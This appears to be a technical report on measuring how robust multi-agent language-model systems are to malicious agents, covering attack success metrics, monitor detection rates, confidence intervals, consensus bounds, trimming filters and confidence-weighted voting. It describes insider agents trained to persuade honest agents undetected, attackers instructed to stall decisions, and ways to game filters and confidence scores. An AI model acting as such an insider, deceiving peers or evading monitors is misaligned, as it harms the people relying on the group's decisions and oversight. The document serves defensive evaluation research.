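In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) distinguish untargeted attacks, which succeed if the group's final answer differs from the correct one, from targeted attacks, which succeed only if the group gives the particular answer the attacker chose. The success rate for untargeted attacks therefore also includes mistakes the group would have made without an attack.

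The answers in this study are free text, and a language model judges whether the attacker succeeded. The researchers also use a score that needs no judge, based on the cosine similarity (cos) between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For untargeted attacks, the score is (1 − cos)/2, where cos measures similarity to the correct answer. For targeted attacks, it is (1 + cos)/2, where cos measures similarity to the attacker's answer. Both scores run from 0 to 1. An answer unrelated to either the correct answer or the attacker's, with a cosine of zero, scores 0.5 on both, although it would be a complete success for an untargeted attacker and a complete failure for a targeted one.

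*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and the measurements must capture those quantities accurately. The paper is about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests, but the conditions also apply to tests with malicious agents. It gives the analogy of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, which would be an invalid comparison however large the sample.

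Differences in the number of attempts can easily break the first condition. An attack that works 10% of the time will work at least once in 20 independent attempts about 88% of the time, and a paper could report either figure as "attack success rate". Rehearsal also matters. Wang, Chen and Gong's attacker refines its messages on a private copy of the system over 15 rounds, and their settings imply 116 candidate sets of messages for each subtask before it sends one. A success rate from that procedure isn't comparable with one from an attacker that writes a single message without testing it.

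The judge can violate the second condition. For instance, if it marks correct answers wrong because they are cautiously worded, a mechanism that produces such answers will look more vulnerable than it is.

The detection rate is the share of attacked runs in which a monitor identifies the malicious agent. In *Persuasion from Within*, a language model reads the transcript of a four-agent debate and tries to name the insider. It succeeded in 58.7% of debates where the insider was an earlier persuader trained by reinforcement learning, and in 13.0% where it was the paper's own trained insider. It also named an insider in 20.5% of debates that had none. A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a monitor that accused every agent would detect every malicious one.

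Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that it flags 5% of honest proposals, then measure how many attacks it catches. Even at that rate, with eight honest agents and independent errors, about 34% of rounds would contain at least one false alarm.

*Persuasion from Within* also combines damage and stealth in an undetected success rate, the share of debates in which the honest majority adopts the attacker's answer and the monitor fails to name the insider. Attacks can rank differently on this measure than on damage alone. The reinforcement-trained persuader described earlier cut honest-agent accuracy to 42.8%, compared with 53.5% for an attacker trained on ranked pairs of messages, but its undetected success rate was lower, at 20.8% against 36.9%. Which ranking matters depends on whether anyone would act on the monitor's report in time.

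### Rounds and model calls

A mechanism can buy robustness with computation, so testers should report the number of rounds and the number of model calls. Lee and colleagues' own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, has each agent score the messages it receives, discard the worst and revise its answer. With n agents and T rounds it needs

n × (1 + 2T)

calls, because each agent answers once and then makes a scoring call and a revising call per round. Seven agents over six rounds make 91 calls, against seven for a plain vote. The natural comparison is therefore with a plain vote that also gets 91 calls, though call counts are themselves a rough measure. A scoring call covers all of an agent's neighbours at once, so it grows longer as the communication graph gets denser.

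The average number of rounds to a decision can mislead if the tester leaves out runs that never finished. Suppose half the runs finish in 10 rounds and half reach a limit of 50. The average is 10 rounds among finished runs and 30 among all runs, but even 30 is too low because the unfinished runs would have taken an unknown number of rounds beyond 50. Attackers may also deliberately try to increase the computation a run uses. In Berdoz and colleagues' game, each agent makes one call for its proposal and one for its vote in every round, so a nine-agent game that reaches the 50-round limit without a decision uses 900 calls.

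### The attack-free baseline

A test of a defence needs results for the group with and without the defence, each measured both with and without an attack. *Persuasion from Within* reports all four results for a game in which three honest agents try to gather at one position on a line. The table gives the share of games in which they succeeded.

| | No attack | Insider directed by a prompt |
|---|---|---|
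| No defence | 45.8% | 32.4% |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | 25.1% | 29.4% |

Without the defence, the attack lowered the rate by 13.4 points. With it, attacked groups did 4.3 points better than unattacked ones. But the defence alone removed almost half of the successes, and under attack, defended groups still agreed slightly less often than undefended ones. Reporting only the change caused by the attack would therefore make the defence appear to give complete protection. Lee and colleagues designed the method for questions with right answers, which may explain why it does poorly at a game where no position is better than another.

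The baseline must also use the same prompts as the attack. Warning honest agents that malicious ones may be present can by itself make them less likely to reach valid consensus. In Berdoz and colleagues' attack-free runs with the larger of two models, agents reached valid consensus in 59.1% of runs with the warning and 75.4% without it. If only the attacked group gets the warning, the tester will attribute the warning's effect to the attacker.

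### Abstaining and erring

Some mechanisms may decline to decide. A mechanism *commits* when it fixes a result and *abstains* when it ends without one. Two rates describe this behaviour:

commit rate = runs that commit to a result / R

invalid-commit rate = runs that commit to an unsound result / R

A mechanism can lower the second measure, the invalid-commit rate, by committing less often. Suppose that in 100 runs mechanism X always commits and is wrong eight times, while mechanism Y commits 20 times and is wrong twice. Their invalid-commit rates are 8% and 2%, so Y looks four times as safe. But 10% of Y's commits were wrong, compared with 8% of X's. Y has the lower invalid-commit rate because it commits less often, not because it is better at telling sound results from corrupted ones.

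Reporting the commit rate next to the invalid-commit rate exposes this and lets readers weigh errors against abstentions themselves. If an error does harm E and an abstention does harm A, the total harm over the 100 runs is 8E under X and 2E + 80A under Y. Y is the better choice only if an error is more than about 13 times as harmful as an abstention. That could easily be true for an irreversible payment when a person can take over the undecided cases. It is less likely if the attacker only wants to block decisions.

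A mechanism with an adjustable threshold has one such pair for each setting. Xu and colleagues varied the lead that an answer needs over its nearest rival. Raising the required lead from one vote to three cut the commit rate from 0.92 to 0.64 against attackers that read the honest messages first, with no invalid commits at either setting. The stricter rule may still be safer, but 50 tasks were too few to show it.

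The invalid-commit rate also depends on which commits count as valid. Xu and colleagues scored commits against both the benchmark's correct label and the answer with the most votes from honest agents, and the two differed on 14 of the 50 tasks. On those tasks, a mechanism that committed the honest agents' top answer would be wrong by the benchmark.

### How much a small sample can show

An observed rate estimates the rate that unlimited runs would give. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures this underlying rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The usual formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails on some results that stress tests need to interpret. After 10 successes in 10 runs, for example, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that the formula's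 intervals are too narrow more generally. In their simulations with 100 data points, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian alternative.

For k successes in n runs, let p = k/n and z = 1.96. The Wilson interval is

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

The 95% Wilson interval contains every underlying success rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is computed from the underlying rate, not the observed one. When all n runs succeed, the lower end is n/(n + 1.96²), or about n/(n + 3.84).

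| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 2% to 40% |

All three results come from Anand and Pappas's ten-trial experiments. A perfect score in ten runs supports only the claim that the mechanism works more than about 72% of the time. That still separates it from the other two results, whose intervals end at 60% and 40%, but ten trials are too few to rank those two against each other. If two settings were equally good and produced four successes between them, chance would split the successes at least as unevenly as three and one 58% of the time. The 30% result comes from the game with four malicious agents and the 10% result from the game with two, so the difference is only weak evidence that extra attackers helped.

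Adding runs narrows the range slowly. Berdoz and colleagues' 25 runs per setting would support a success rate above 87% if every run succeeded. Supporting a rate of 90% would take 35 runs, all successful, while 95% would take 73 and 99% would take 381. Comparing mechanisms takes more runs. A tester needs roughly 200 runs of each mechanism for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that succeeds 80% of the time and one that succeeds 90% of the time.

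The same reasoning applies when no failures occur. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives a one-sided 95% upper bound. For 50 runs the bound is 5.8%, which Xu and colleagues report for their 50 runs with no invalid commits. The upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval is higher, at 7.1%, because it allows only 2.5% for each end. So a mechanism with no failures in 50 runs might still fail once in 20. Lowering the one-sided bound below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure.

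Other intervals give similar answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a comparison of methods for small evaluations, found that the Wilson interval and the Bayesian Jeffreys interval did best on yes-or-no data. The Wilson interval can be slightly too optimistic about mechanisms that nearly always succeed. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), its coverage falls to 89% in the worst case, with 11 observations and a true rate of 95%. The more cautious Clopper–Pearson interval would put the lower limit for 10 successes in 10 runs at 69% instead of the Wilson interval's 72%.

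These calculations assume independent observations, but the answers of agents in the same discussion are not independent. If seven agents each answer ten questions and every discussion ends in agreement, the 70 answers amount to only ten results. Testers should therefore count runs or questions, not individual agents' answers, when they compute an interval.

### Tolerance curves and thresholds

A *tolerance curve* plots a mechanism's success rate against the number or share of malicious agents. Its first point, at B = 0, is the attack-free baseline. Anand and Pappas plot such curves with Wilson intervals around each point.

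A *tolerance threshold* reduces the curve to one number. It is the largest B for which the lower confidence bound on the success rate is above a chosen level at that B and every smaller one. Smaller values are included because a noisy curve can dip below the level and then recover. The invented results below assume 50 runs at each value of B.

| Malicious agents | Successes in 50 runs | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
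|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 98% | 90% to nearly 100% |
| 1 | 46 | 92% | 81% to 97% |
| 2 | 43 | 86% | 74% to 93% |
| 3 | 30 | 60% | 46% to 72% |

If the required success rate is 80%, the threshold is one malicious agent, because the observed rate with two is 86% but its lower bound is 74%. With 250 runs and the same observed rates, the lower bound for two malicious agents would rise to 81% and the threshold would become two. With ten runs per point, no mechanism could meet the 80% requirement, since even a perfect score has a lower bound of 72%. Readers can therefore interpret a threshold only if the tester also reports the required success rate and the number of runs.

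Berdoz and colleagues kept eight honest agents and added malicious ones, so the group grew with the number of malicious agents. In their attack-free runs, larger groups agreed less often, so part of any decline in agreement could come from size alone. A control group of the same total size, with honest agents in place of the malicious ones, would separate the effect of group size from that of malicious behavior.

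Replacing honest agents with malicious ones keeps the group size fixed but changes which honest agents remain. Lee and colleagues kept four strong honest agents in a group of seven and replaced two weak honest agents, one at a time, with malicious ones. Under confidence-weighted voting in a fully connected group, the accuracy of the honest agents' majority vote rose from 36.7% with one malicious agent to 60.0% with three. Some of that rise may be chance, since the test used only 30 problems. The replacements also removed the weakest agents from the honest agents' vote, which could raise its accuracy even if the attack did more harm.

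Finally, each curve describes one attack. With a single insider and no defence, consensus rates in *Persuasion from Within* ranged from 32.5% to 14.0% depending on how the researchers built the insider. A tester who tries several attacks should plot the system's lowest success rate at each B, since a real attacker would choose the most damaging method. But the lowest of several noisy rates tends to be too low, because an attack can look the most damaging partly by chance. Rerunning the worst attack and reporting only the new results removes this bias.

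## Reaching agreement on a number

A game in which agents only have to agree on a number leaves out most of what makes group decisions hard. No number is better than another, so the agents need no expertise, and an honest agent loses nothing by giving up its own number. Groups of small language models still often fail to agree, even when every member is honest.

### The game without attackers

Berdoz and colleagues run their game as follows:

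1. The simulator gives each honest agent a random starting number between 0 and 50. Malicious agents get none.
2. In each round, every agent reads a summary of the previous round, with all the numbers and shortened versions of the explanations. It then writes a private note, a number and a public explanation.
3. The simulator broadcasts the number and the explanation to everyone.
4. Each agent looks at the new numbers and votes on whether to stop.
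5. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

The agents ran on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In 600 games without attackers, 41.6% ended in valid consensus. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller one in 15.8%. Groups of four agents succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of sixteen 33.3%. Games with either model often ran out of rounds.

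The warning about malicious agents lowered the 14B model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1% and doubled the time it took to agree. But the other prompt states that there are no malicious agents and tells each agent to trust the others, so the 16-point gap reflects the difference between a warning and a reassurance. A prompt that didn't mention malicious agents might produce a rate somewhere in between.

The prompts also include no rule for choosing among the starting numbers. Each agent is instructed to look at what most agents are proposing, but often no number has a majority. If eight agents draw evenly from 51 integers, all eight numbers differ in about 56% of games. The agents must then all break the tie the same way without having agreed on a method. An instruction to adopt the lowest number from the first round would solve the attack-free game almost at once. The 41.6% therefore measures how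 well these models improvise a procedure, and a designer who supplied a procedure could expect better results.

### Stalled games under attack

Berdoz and colleagues then combined eight honest 14B agents with one to four malicious ones and played 25 games per setting. A single malicious agent made the success rate collapse. Most failures were timeouts, and invalid consensus stayed rare. The researchers conclude that malicious agents mainly harm liveness and seldom corrupt the agreed value.

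The instructions to the malicious agents favour that outcome. A malicious agent wins if the game stops while the honest agents hold different numbers, or if it reaches the deadline without agreement. The malicious agents are told to seek "confusion or division" and advised that voting to continue is usually best. They are not told to pull the group toward a number of their own choosing, so the low rate of invalid consensus is only weak evidence that the honest agents would have resisted an attacker that tried to do so.

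The voting rule also helps the attackers, because the two-thirds majority needed to stop is calculated from all agents, including malicious ones. The last column below shows how many honest agents can withhold their votes without preventing the game from ending, if no malicious agent votes to stop.

| Malicious agents | Group size | Size required by 3B + 1 | Votes needed to stop | Honest votes to spare |
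|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

With three or four malicious agents, a single honest agent that hesitates to vote to stop can keep the game going. Occasional hesitation would not matter much over 50 rounds. If each honest agent voted to stop nine times out of ten once they all agreed, all eight would vote to stop in 43% of rounds, and the game would soon end. For the threshold to cause many timeouts, honest agents would have to withhold their stop votes consistently.

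The prompt gives honest agents a reason not to vote to stop. Under one of its rules, all agents must propose the same value to win, and an agent that follows this literally will never vote to stop while a malicious agent proposes something else. Other lines in the prompt require only the honest agents to match, and add that malicious agents "may never agree, and that's okay". But an honest agent can't tell which of the others are honest. If eight agents propose 20 and one proposes 45, the ninth could be malicious, or it could be an honest agent that hasn't changed its value yet. Some of the timeouts may therefore come from honest agents that had agreed on a value but didn't vote to stop because another agent still differed.

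The malicious agents mostly did not try the opposite attack, which is to end the game while the honest agents are still on different numbers. With four malicious agents among twelve, this takes only four honest agents voting to stop too early. That outcome counts as a win for the attackers under the first set of instructions, but the voting instructions do not mention it.

The setting with four malicious agents has fewer than the thirteen agents that the 3B + 1 bound requires, but this does not explain the failures there. Because the agents cannot equivocate, ordinary agreement needs only 2B + 1 of them, or nine when B is four. A suitable procedure could therefore have brought the honest agents to agreement in all four settings.

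### A validity rule that no procedure can guarantee

Berdoz and colleagues also require the final number to be one that an honest agent started with, which is much harder to ensure than agreement.

Computer scientists call the task with this requirement *strong consensus*. Neiger (1993), in *Distributed Consensus Revisited*, a technical report that preceded a 1994 paper, showed that the number of processors that must remain correct depends on how many different values they can propose. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Fault-Tolerant Consensus with Voting Validity*, state Neiger's limit as a formula. With m possible values and up to B malicious agents, no procedure can guarantee strong consensus if

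N ≤ m × B.

A case with nine agents, one of them malicious, shows why. Suppose the nine announce different starting numbers and the procedure leads them to 31, which came from agent 7. Now suppose agent 7 is the malicious one and invented the 31, but otherwise followed the procedure. The other eight agents receive the same messages as before, so they again settle on 31, a number that no honest agent started with. The same argument works for whichever number the procedure picks. Neither a ban on equivocation nor a signature requirement prevents this, because agent 7 sends everyone the same number under its own signature.

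A number is safe only if at least B + 1 agents start with it, which guarantees that at least one of them is honest. When N is at most m × B, the starting numbers can be distributed so that no number is shared by B + 1 agents.

Berdoz and colleagues' game has 51 possible numbers, so tolerating one malicious agent would require a group of at least 52, and tolerating four would require at least 205. Their groups had nine to twelve members. With nine agents and one attacker, a guarantee is possible only if the game allows no more than eight numbers. The rule is practical for such small sets of values, and *Efficient and Player-Optimal Strong Consensus* (Fitzi and Garay, 2002) presents efficient protocols for it.

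The limit rules out a guarantee, but a group can still satisfy the rule most of the time. In about 44% of games, at least two of the eight honest agents will draw the same number, which is then safe against a single attacker. In the other games, the group could pick one of the nine announced numbers at random and be right eight times out of nine. With four attackers announcing numbers, a random pick would be right two times out of three. So part of any shortfall from 100% could be unavoidable against an attacker that poses as an honest agent with an ordinary starting number. The attackers in these tests had other instructions, and the observed failures were mostly timeouts, so this limit probably explains few of them, though it would matter a great deal in a test with better attackers.

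*On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) lists several weaker standards that a procedure can always meet. It calls Berdoz and colleagues' rule *correct-proposal validity*. Under *convex-hull validity*, the result only has to lie between the lowest and highest honest proposals, and under *median validity* it has to be close to the median of the honest proposals. When everyone sees the same list and most agents are honest, the median of the list always satisfies convex-hull validity. By that standard, each of the four attacked settings has a perfect solution, so any failure comes from the agents or the rules of the game.

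However, convex-hull validity can be too lenient. Eight numbers drawn at random between 0 and 50 span about 39 on average, so an attacker could choose a result from more than three quarters of the scale and it would still count as valid. A narrower range of starting values would test steering better. A tester could also report how far the result lies from the honest agents' median, which would show an attacker's influence even when every result falls inside the range.

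### Trimming extreme values

Anand and Pappas wanted to know whether classical algorithms could repair the failures that Berdoz and colleagues had found. Their game is simpler, requiring only agreement, with no vote on stopping. The agents exchange numbers without explanations and see only the previous round. Fifteen honest agents ran on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with only 3 billion parameters, and were prompted to move toward the bulk of the other proposals.

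Without malicious agents, the honest agents agreed in 60% to 90% of games, depending on the settings. The rate fell steadily as the number of malicious agents rose, even when it was well within the limit set by N ≥ 3B + 1, which allows up to seven malicious agents alongside fifteen honest ones. With six malicious agents, the honest agents failed to agree in all 30 games. Ten of those games ran for 10 rounds, ten for 20 and ten for 30, so a lack of time was not the problem.

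The remedy is the filter described earlier, which discards the f lowest and f highest numbers before an agent chooses its next one. It belongs to a family of methods called *mean-subsequence-reduced*, or MSR. The classical algorithm computes the next number with a formula, typically a type of average. Anand and Pappas replaced the formula with the language model, which receives only the remaining numbers but can still give any answer.

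Suppose f is 2 and five honest agents hold the values 20, 22, 24, 25 and 26. Two malicious agents can report extreme values or values within the honest range.

| | Attackers at 1 and 49 | Both attackers at 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted list | 1, 20, 22, 24, 25, 26, 49 | 20, 22, 23, 23, 24, 25, 26 |
| Discarded at the low end | 1, 20 | 20, 22 |
| Discarded at the high end | 26, 49 | 25, 26 |
| Numbers left | 22, 24, 25 | 23, 23, 24 |
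| Median of the numbers left | 24 | 23 |

The filter removes both attackers' numbers in the first attack, along with the honest 20 and 26. In the second, it removes four honest numbers and keeps both malicious ones, which now make up two thirds of the numbers each honest agent sees. An agent that moves toward the bulk of those numbers will choose 23. The group has then reached valid consensus under Anand and Pappas's definition, but not under Berdoz and colleagues' definition, because no honest agent started with 23.

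If at most f agents are malicious, any malicious number above the highest honest one must be among the top f, so the filter discards it. The same holds at the low end, so every remaining number lies within the honest range. In this example, the attackers can place the median anywhere from 22 to 25, but not outside that range. The filter does not identify malicious agents, and it can discard honest agents' numbers instead of theirs.

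In Anand and Pappas's experiments, the filter raised the agreement rate to nearly 100% on complete graphs, where every agent hears every other. At the highest randomness setting they tried, unfiltered groups with two or four malicious agents never agreed in ten games, while filtered groups agreed in all ten games with two malicious agents and in nine of ten with four.

### Why success beyond the bound is not a stronger guarantee

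The filter kept working when the number of malicious agents exceeded the 3B + 1 limit. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that *some* strategy succeeds beyond that limit. These attackers used a strategy that the filter handles by design.

With nine malicious agents and fifteen honest ones, the group has 24 members, while the bound would require 28. Anand and Pappas set f equal to the true number of malicious agents, so the filter discards nine numbers from each end. The attackers have instructions to split between the top and bottom of the scale, with four or five at each end. The filter therefore removes all their numbers, along with the outermost honest ones, and leaves six honest numbers. Every honest agent then chooses from the same six, as if there had been no attack.

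The 3B + 1 limit also does not apply to this test, because the malicious agents can only broadcast. With fifteen honest agents, taking the median would work against up to fourteen malicious ones.

A better attacker would stay inside the honest range and exploit language models' imperfect instruction-following. Suppose three honest agents are on 22 and two on 25. If both attackers say 25, the numbers left after filtering are 22, 25 and 25, and the honest agents should all move to 25. If two of the three on 22 fail to move, the attackers switch to 22 in the next round. The remaining numbers are then 22, 22 and 25, so the apparent majority is now 22. Agents that applied a fixed rule would agree after the first round and end the attack, but agents that sometimes fail to follow it could keep switching between the two numbers for a long time. Anand and Pappas did not try such an attack. A related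 filter in *Persuasion from Within* raised the consensus rate from 30.4% to 66.1% against an insider choosing random positions, but only from 14.0% to 23.3% against one trained for the attack.

### The wrong f, and graphs with gaps

A designer rarely knows how many agents are malicious. Anand and Pappas therefore fixed f, the assumed number of malicious agents, at 6 while the true number was zero, two or four. Groups that used the filter agreed in all ten games at each setting, while groups without it agreed in 60%, 30% and 20% of games, respectively.

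Even with no malicious agents, discarding twelve of fifteen honest numbers raised the agreement rate from 60% to 100%. Anand and Pappas explain that the surviving honest values remain tightly clustered. The filter seems to help mainly by giving every agent the same short list of central numbers, which makes it easy to pick the same one. Some of its benefit under attack must also come from this, so comparing filtered and unfiltered groups overstates how much the filter protects against malicious agents. A fairer comparison would give the unfiltered group another way to coordinate, such as an instruction to take the median.

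Overestimating f has a limit, because in a group of fifteen, f = 7 leaves one number and f = 8 leaves none. Underestimating f is more dangerous, and these experiments did not cover it. In the example above, if f is 1 and both attackers say 49, the filter discards 20 and one of the 49s, leaving 22, 24, 25, 26 and 49. An agent that took the midpoint between the lowest and highest remaining numbers would move to 35.5, far outside the honest range. An agent that took the median would move to 25, so the choice of update rule matters more when the filter is too weak.

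When the communication graph doesn't link every pair of agents, each agent trims only the numbers it receives from its neighbours, and two groups of honest agents might filter each other out. Suppose one group holds the value 20 and the other holds 30. If each agent hears from no more than f members of the other group, it discards all their numbers as extremes, and the groups never agree, even without an attacker. The classical condition rules this out. It requires that, for any choice of up to B agents as malicious and any two separate groups picked from the rest, at least one group contains an agent that hears from f + 1 or more non-malicious agents outside its group.

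The graph that Anand and Pappas checked exhaustively meets this condition for up to four malicious agents but not for five. In their games on this graph, agents without the filter already agreed at a high rate with up to four malicious agents and did worse with more. With up to four, agents using the filter did at least as well, but the filter added little. The researchers attribute this to the dense connections among the honest majority.

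That explanation is incomplete, because a complete graph is even denser, and unfiltered agents did badly there with four malicious agents. Perhaps a 3-billion-parameter model performs better with a shorter list of numbers. The decline after four malicious agents does not confirm the theorem, which describes agents that apply the filter and a fixed update formula. The unfiltered language models used neither, and adding malicious agents would probably have lowered their success rate whatever the theoretical limit was.

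### Group size and stronger models

The attack-free failures could mean that language models in general are bad at agreeing, or only that these models were too small. Results from a simpler task suggest large differences between models. In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia had groups of agents choose between two meaningless options. The simulation starts with the group evenly split. It then repeatedly picks one agent at random, shows it the current choices of all the others, and asks which option it wants to support. The agents have no memory, and the prompt does not ask them to agree.

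Most models tended to follow the majority, and a single formula describes how strongly. Let m be the lead of the first option, counted as its supporters minus the other option's supporters, divided by the group size. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is approximately

P(m) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × m)],

where β is the *majority force*. If β is zero, the agent flips a coin. In a group split 60 to 40, m is 0.2, and an agent joins the larger side with a probability of 60% if β is 1 and 77% if β is 3.

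If β is below 1, no lasting majority forms. Above 1, a majority forms, but unanimity requires a higher β, because even in a unanimous group each agent has a small chance, roughly e^(−2β), of choosing the other option. In a group of N agents, about N × e^(−2β) are therefore expected to do so each time everyone has had a turn. This number falls below one when β exceeds ½ × ln N. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold by another route. It is about 2 for 50 agents and about 3.5 for 1,000.

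For most models, β falls as the group grows while the threshold rises, so each of these models has a group size beyond which unanimity becomes very unlikely. A 2024 preprint of the paper, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, puts this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold in groups of 1,000, the largest tested. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo reached it in none.

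These limits are far above the groups of four to sixteen in which the Qwen3 models struggled, but the tasks differ. When a group is evenly split between two options, a small fluctuation is enough to put one in the lead, whereas with 51 numbers to choose from, every agent may hold a different one. De Marzo and colleagues' agents also move one at a time, so each responds to the current state of the group. When all agents move at once, the half on 20 and the half on 30 can swap numbers and be no closer to agreement. De Marzo and colleagues' task also has no invalid options, and no agent has to decide when to stop. A model could therefore coordinate a thousand agents on this task and still run out of time in Berdoz and colleagues' game.

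De Marzo and colleagues did not include malicious agents, but their formula suggests that the models that agree most easily would also be the easiest for attackers to sway when opinion is evenly split. Suppose 40 honest agents are evenly split and ten malicious agents permanently back the first option, which makes the split 30 to 20. The next honest agent to choose has a 77% chance of joining the attackers' side if β is 3, compared with 60% if β is 1.

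More recent models can still fail to agree on numbers. *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) gave groups of GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 agents a staffing problem. Four agents each held one private fact and spent ten rounds stating how many workers each of three roles needed. Gao counted the agents as agreeing if their final figures for every role were within one worker of each other. They agreed in 92.9% of runs when they could read each other's explanations, but in 8.8% when they saw only the numbers. On a harder version with six agents, in which two facts described the same contract and another contract had been cancelled, the rates were 41.7% and 15.8%.

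Model strength alone did not determine whether groups succeeded. On the harder version with explanations, groups of Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents finished in agreement and close to the right answer in all 40 runs, while groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents did so in five. These rates aren't directly comparable with those from the other number games, because Gao's agents had private reasons for their figures and nobody asked them to agree. Their prompt stated that the group's decision would be the median of their answers. That median was close to the correct staffing level in 68.3% of the 240 harder runs with explanations, including 72 runs in which the agents still disagreed.

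## Voting weighted by confidence

If four out of seven agents make the same mistake, a majority vote makes that mistake the group's answer. One possible remedy is to weight each agent's vote by its confidence. Zheng and colleagues built a mechanism on this idea and reported that it withstands six malicious agents out of seven, far more than the 3B + 1 bound allows. Lee and colleagues later tested the same mechanism against one agent that lied about its confidence. On one set of competition problems, no honest agent finished with a right answer to any problem.

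### How the mechanism works

The mechanism is called CP-WBFT, short for "confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerant" consensus. Each agent first answers alone and receives a confidence score between 0 and 1, and then the mechanism runs two more stages.

1. Each agent compares its score with those of its neighbours in the communication graph. If a neighbour has a higher score, the agent adopts that neighbour's answer.
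2. For each remaining answer, the mechanism averages the scores of the agents that hold it. The answer with the highest average wins, and the number of supporters only breaks ties.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, the 2026 conference version of the paper by Zheng, Chen and colleagues, illustrates this with three agents. Two answer 1, with confidences of 0.40 and 0.60, and the third answers 2, with a confidence of 0.80. CP-WBFT averages the confidences for each answer, so answer 2 wins by 0.80 to 0.50. A standard weighted vote would add them, and answer 1 would win by 1.00 to 0.80. Under CP-WBFT, an extra supporter doesn't by itself strengthen an answer, and one who is less confident than the current average weakens it.

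The scores come from one of two probes. With the prompt probe, the model states its confidence along with its answer, and the prompt defines each range of scores (0.8 to 1.0, for example, means "completely certain"). This probe works with any model, including those available only through a paid interface.

The hidden-state probe estimates confidence from the numbers a model computes internally while producing an answer, not from what the model writes about its confidence. It takes these numbers from one chosen layer, averages them over the answer's tokens, and compresses the result from 4,096 numbers to 256. A simple classifier, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, then estimates the probability that the answer is right. On test questions, the classifiers correctly judged 84% to 85% of arithmetic answers and 93% to 95% of responses to safety questions. The probe requires access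 to the model's internals, so it can't be used with closed models.

### Six "malicious" agents that followed the procedure

Zheng and colleagues tested groups of seven agents, one honest and six they called Byzantine. They used ten school arithmetic problems and ten questions from XSTest, a benchmark that checks whether models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game. With the hidden-state probe and a complete graph, the share of agents with the right answer rose from 14.29% to 100% on both tasks.

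Nearly all of that gain comes from the six supposedly malicious agents. They must have compared their scores with the honest agent's and replaced their own answers with the right one, as honest agents are supposed to do under this procedure.

The paper's appendix confirms this. The "malicious" agents ran on a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, while the honest agent ran on Llama 3.1 8B. In the tests of the prompt probe, the two models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. The weaker agents received ordinary instructions to be a helpful assistant and solve the problem, and in the prompt probe tests their instructions also included assessing their confidence honestly. The attack strategies listed in the appendix differ only in where the weaker agents are placed in the graph. By this report's definitions, all seven agents were honest and B was zero.

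Results on the other graphs fit this reading. All seven agents finished with the right answer when the honest agent was at the centre of a star, linked to every other agent. Two did when it was on the edge of the star, three in a chain, and four in a tree. These counts match the honest agent plus its immediate neighbours, as one round of adoption would produce. The group's answer was right every time, even when only two of the seven agents held it, because the second stage chooses by average confidence.

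The six weaker agents also behaved almost like a single agent, because they were copies of the same model with the same prompt, a fixed random seed and little or no randomness. In one published example, all six answer 18 with a score of 0.005, while the honest agent gives the correct answer, 6, with a score of 0.656. Each question was therefore effectively one comparison between two models' scores. Repeating that comparison on seven graphs, or with fourteen weaker agents instead of six, adds very little evidence. Ten successes in ten comparisons support a success rate above about 72%, and only for questions like these, which the researchers had picked because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one didn't.

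A third task, with ten commonsense questions, suggests how much that selection may have helped. The hidden-state probe again produced the right group answer every time. But in the best configurations the paper lists for this task, the probe scored a random right answer above a random wrong one at most 72% of the time. If the ten questions had been typical, and comparing scores from two models is no easier than comparing scores from one, the chance of ten successes would have been under 4%.

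The prompt probe did worse. These are its results on the complete graph, again with six weaker agents and one stronger one.

| Task | Agents right before | Agents right after | Group answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 70.0% | 90.0% | 90% |
| Safety questions | 25.7% | 30.0% | 30% |
| Commonsense questions | 41.4% | 50.0% | 50% |

The arithmetic result is less impressive than it looks because the "malicious" agents were usually right. An initial accuracy of 70% means that 4.9 of the seven agents were right on the average problem. Even if the stronger agent was always right, the six others were right at least 65% of the time. On the safety questions, stated confidence was sometimes a poor guide even though no agent was lying. Adopting confident answers reduced the share of agents with a right answer from 20.0% to 8.6% in the tree, and from 17.1% to 4.3% in the star with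 a weaker agent at the centre.

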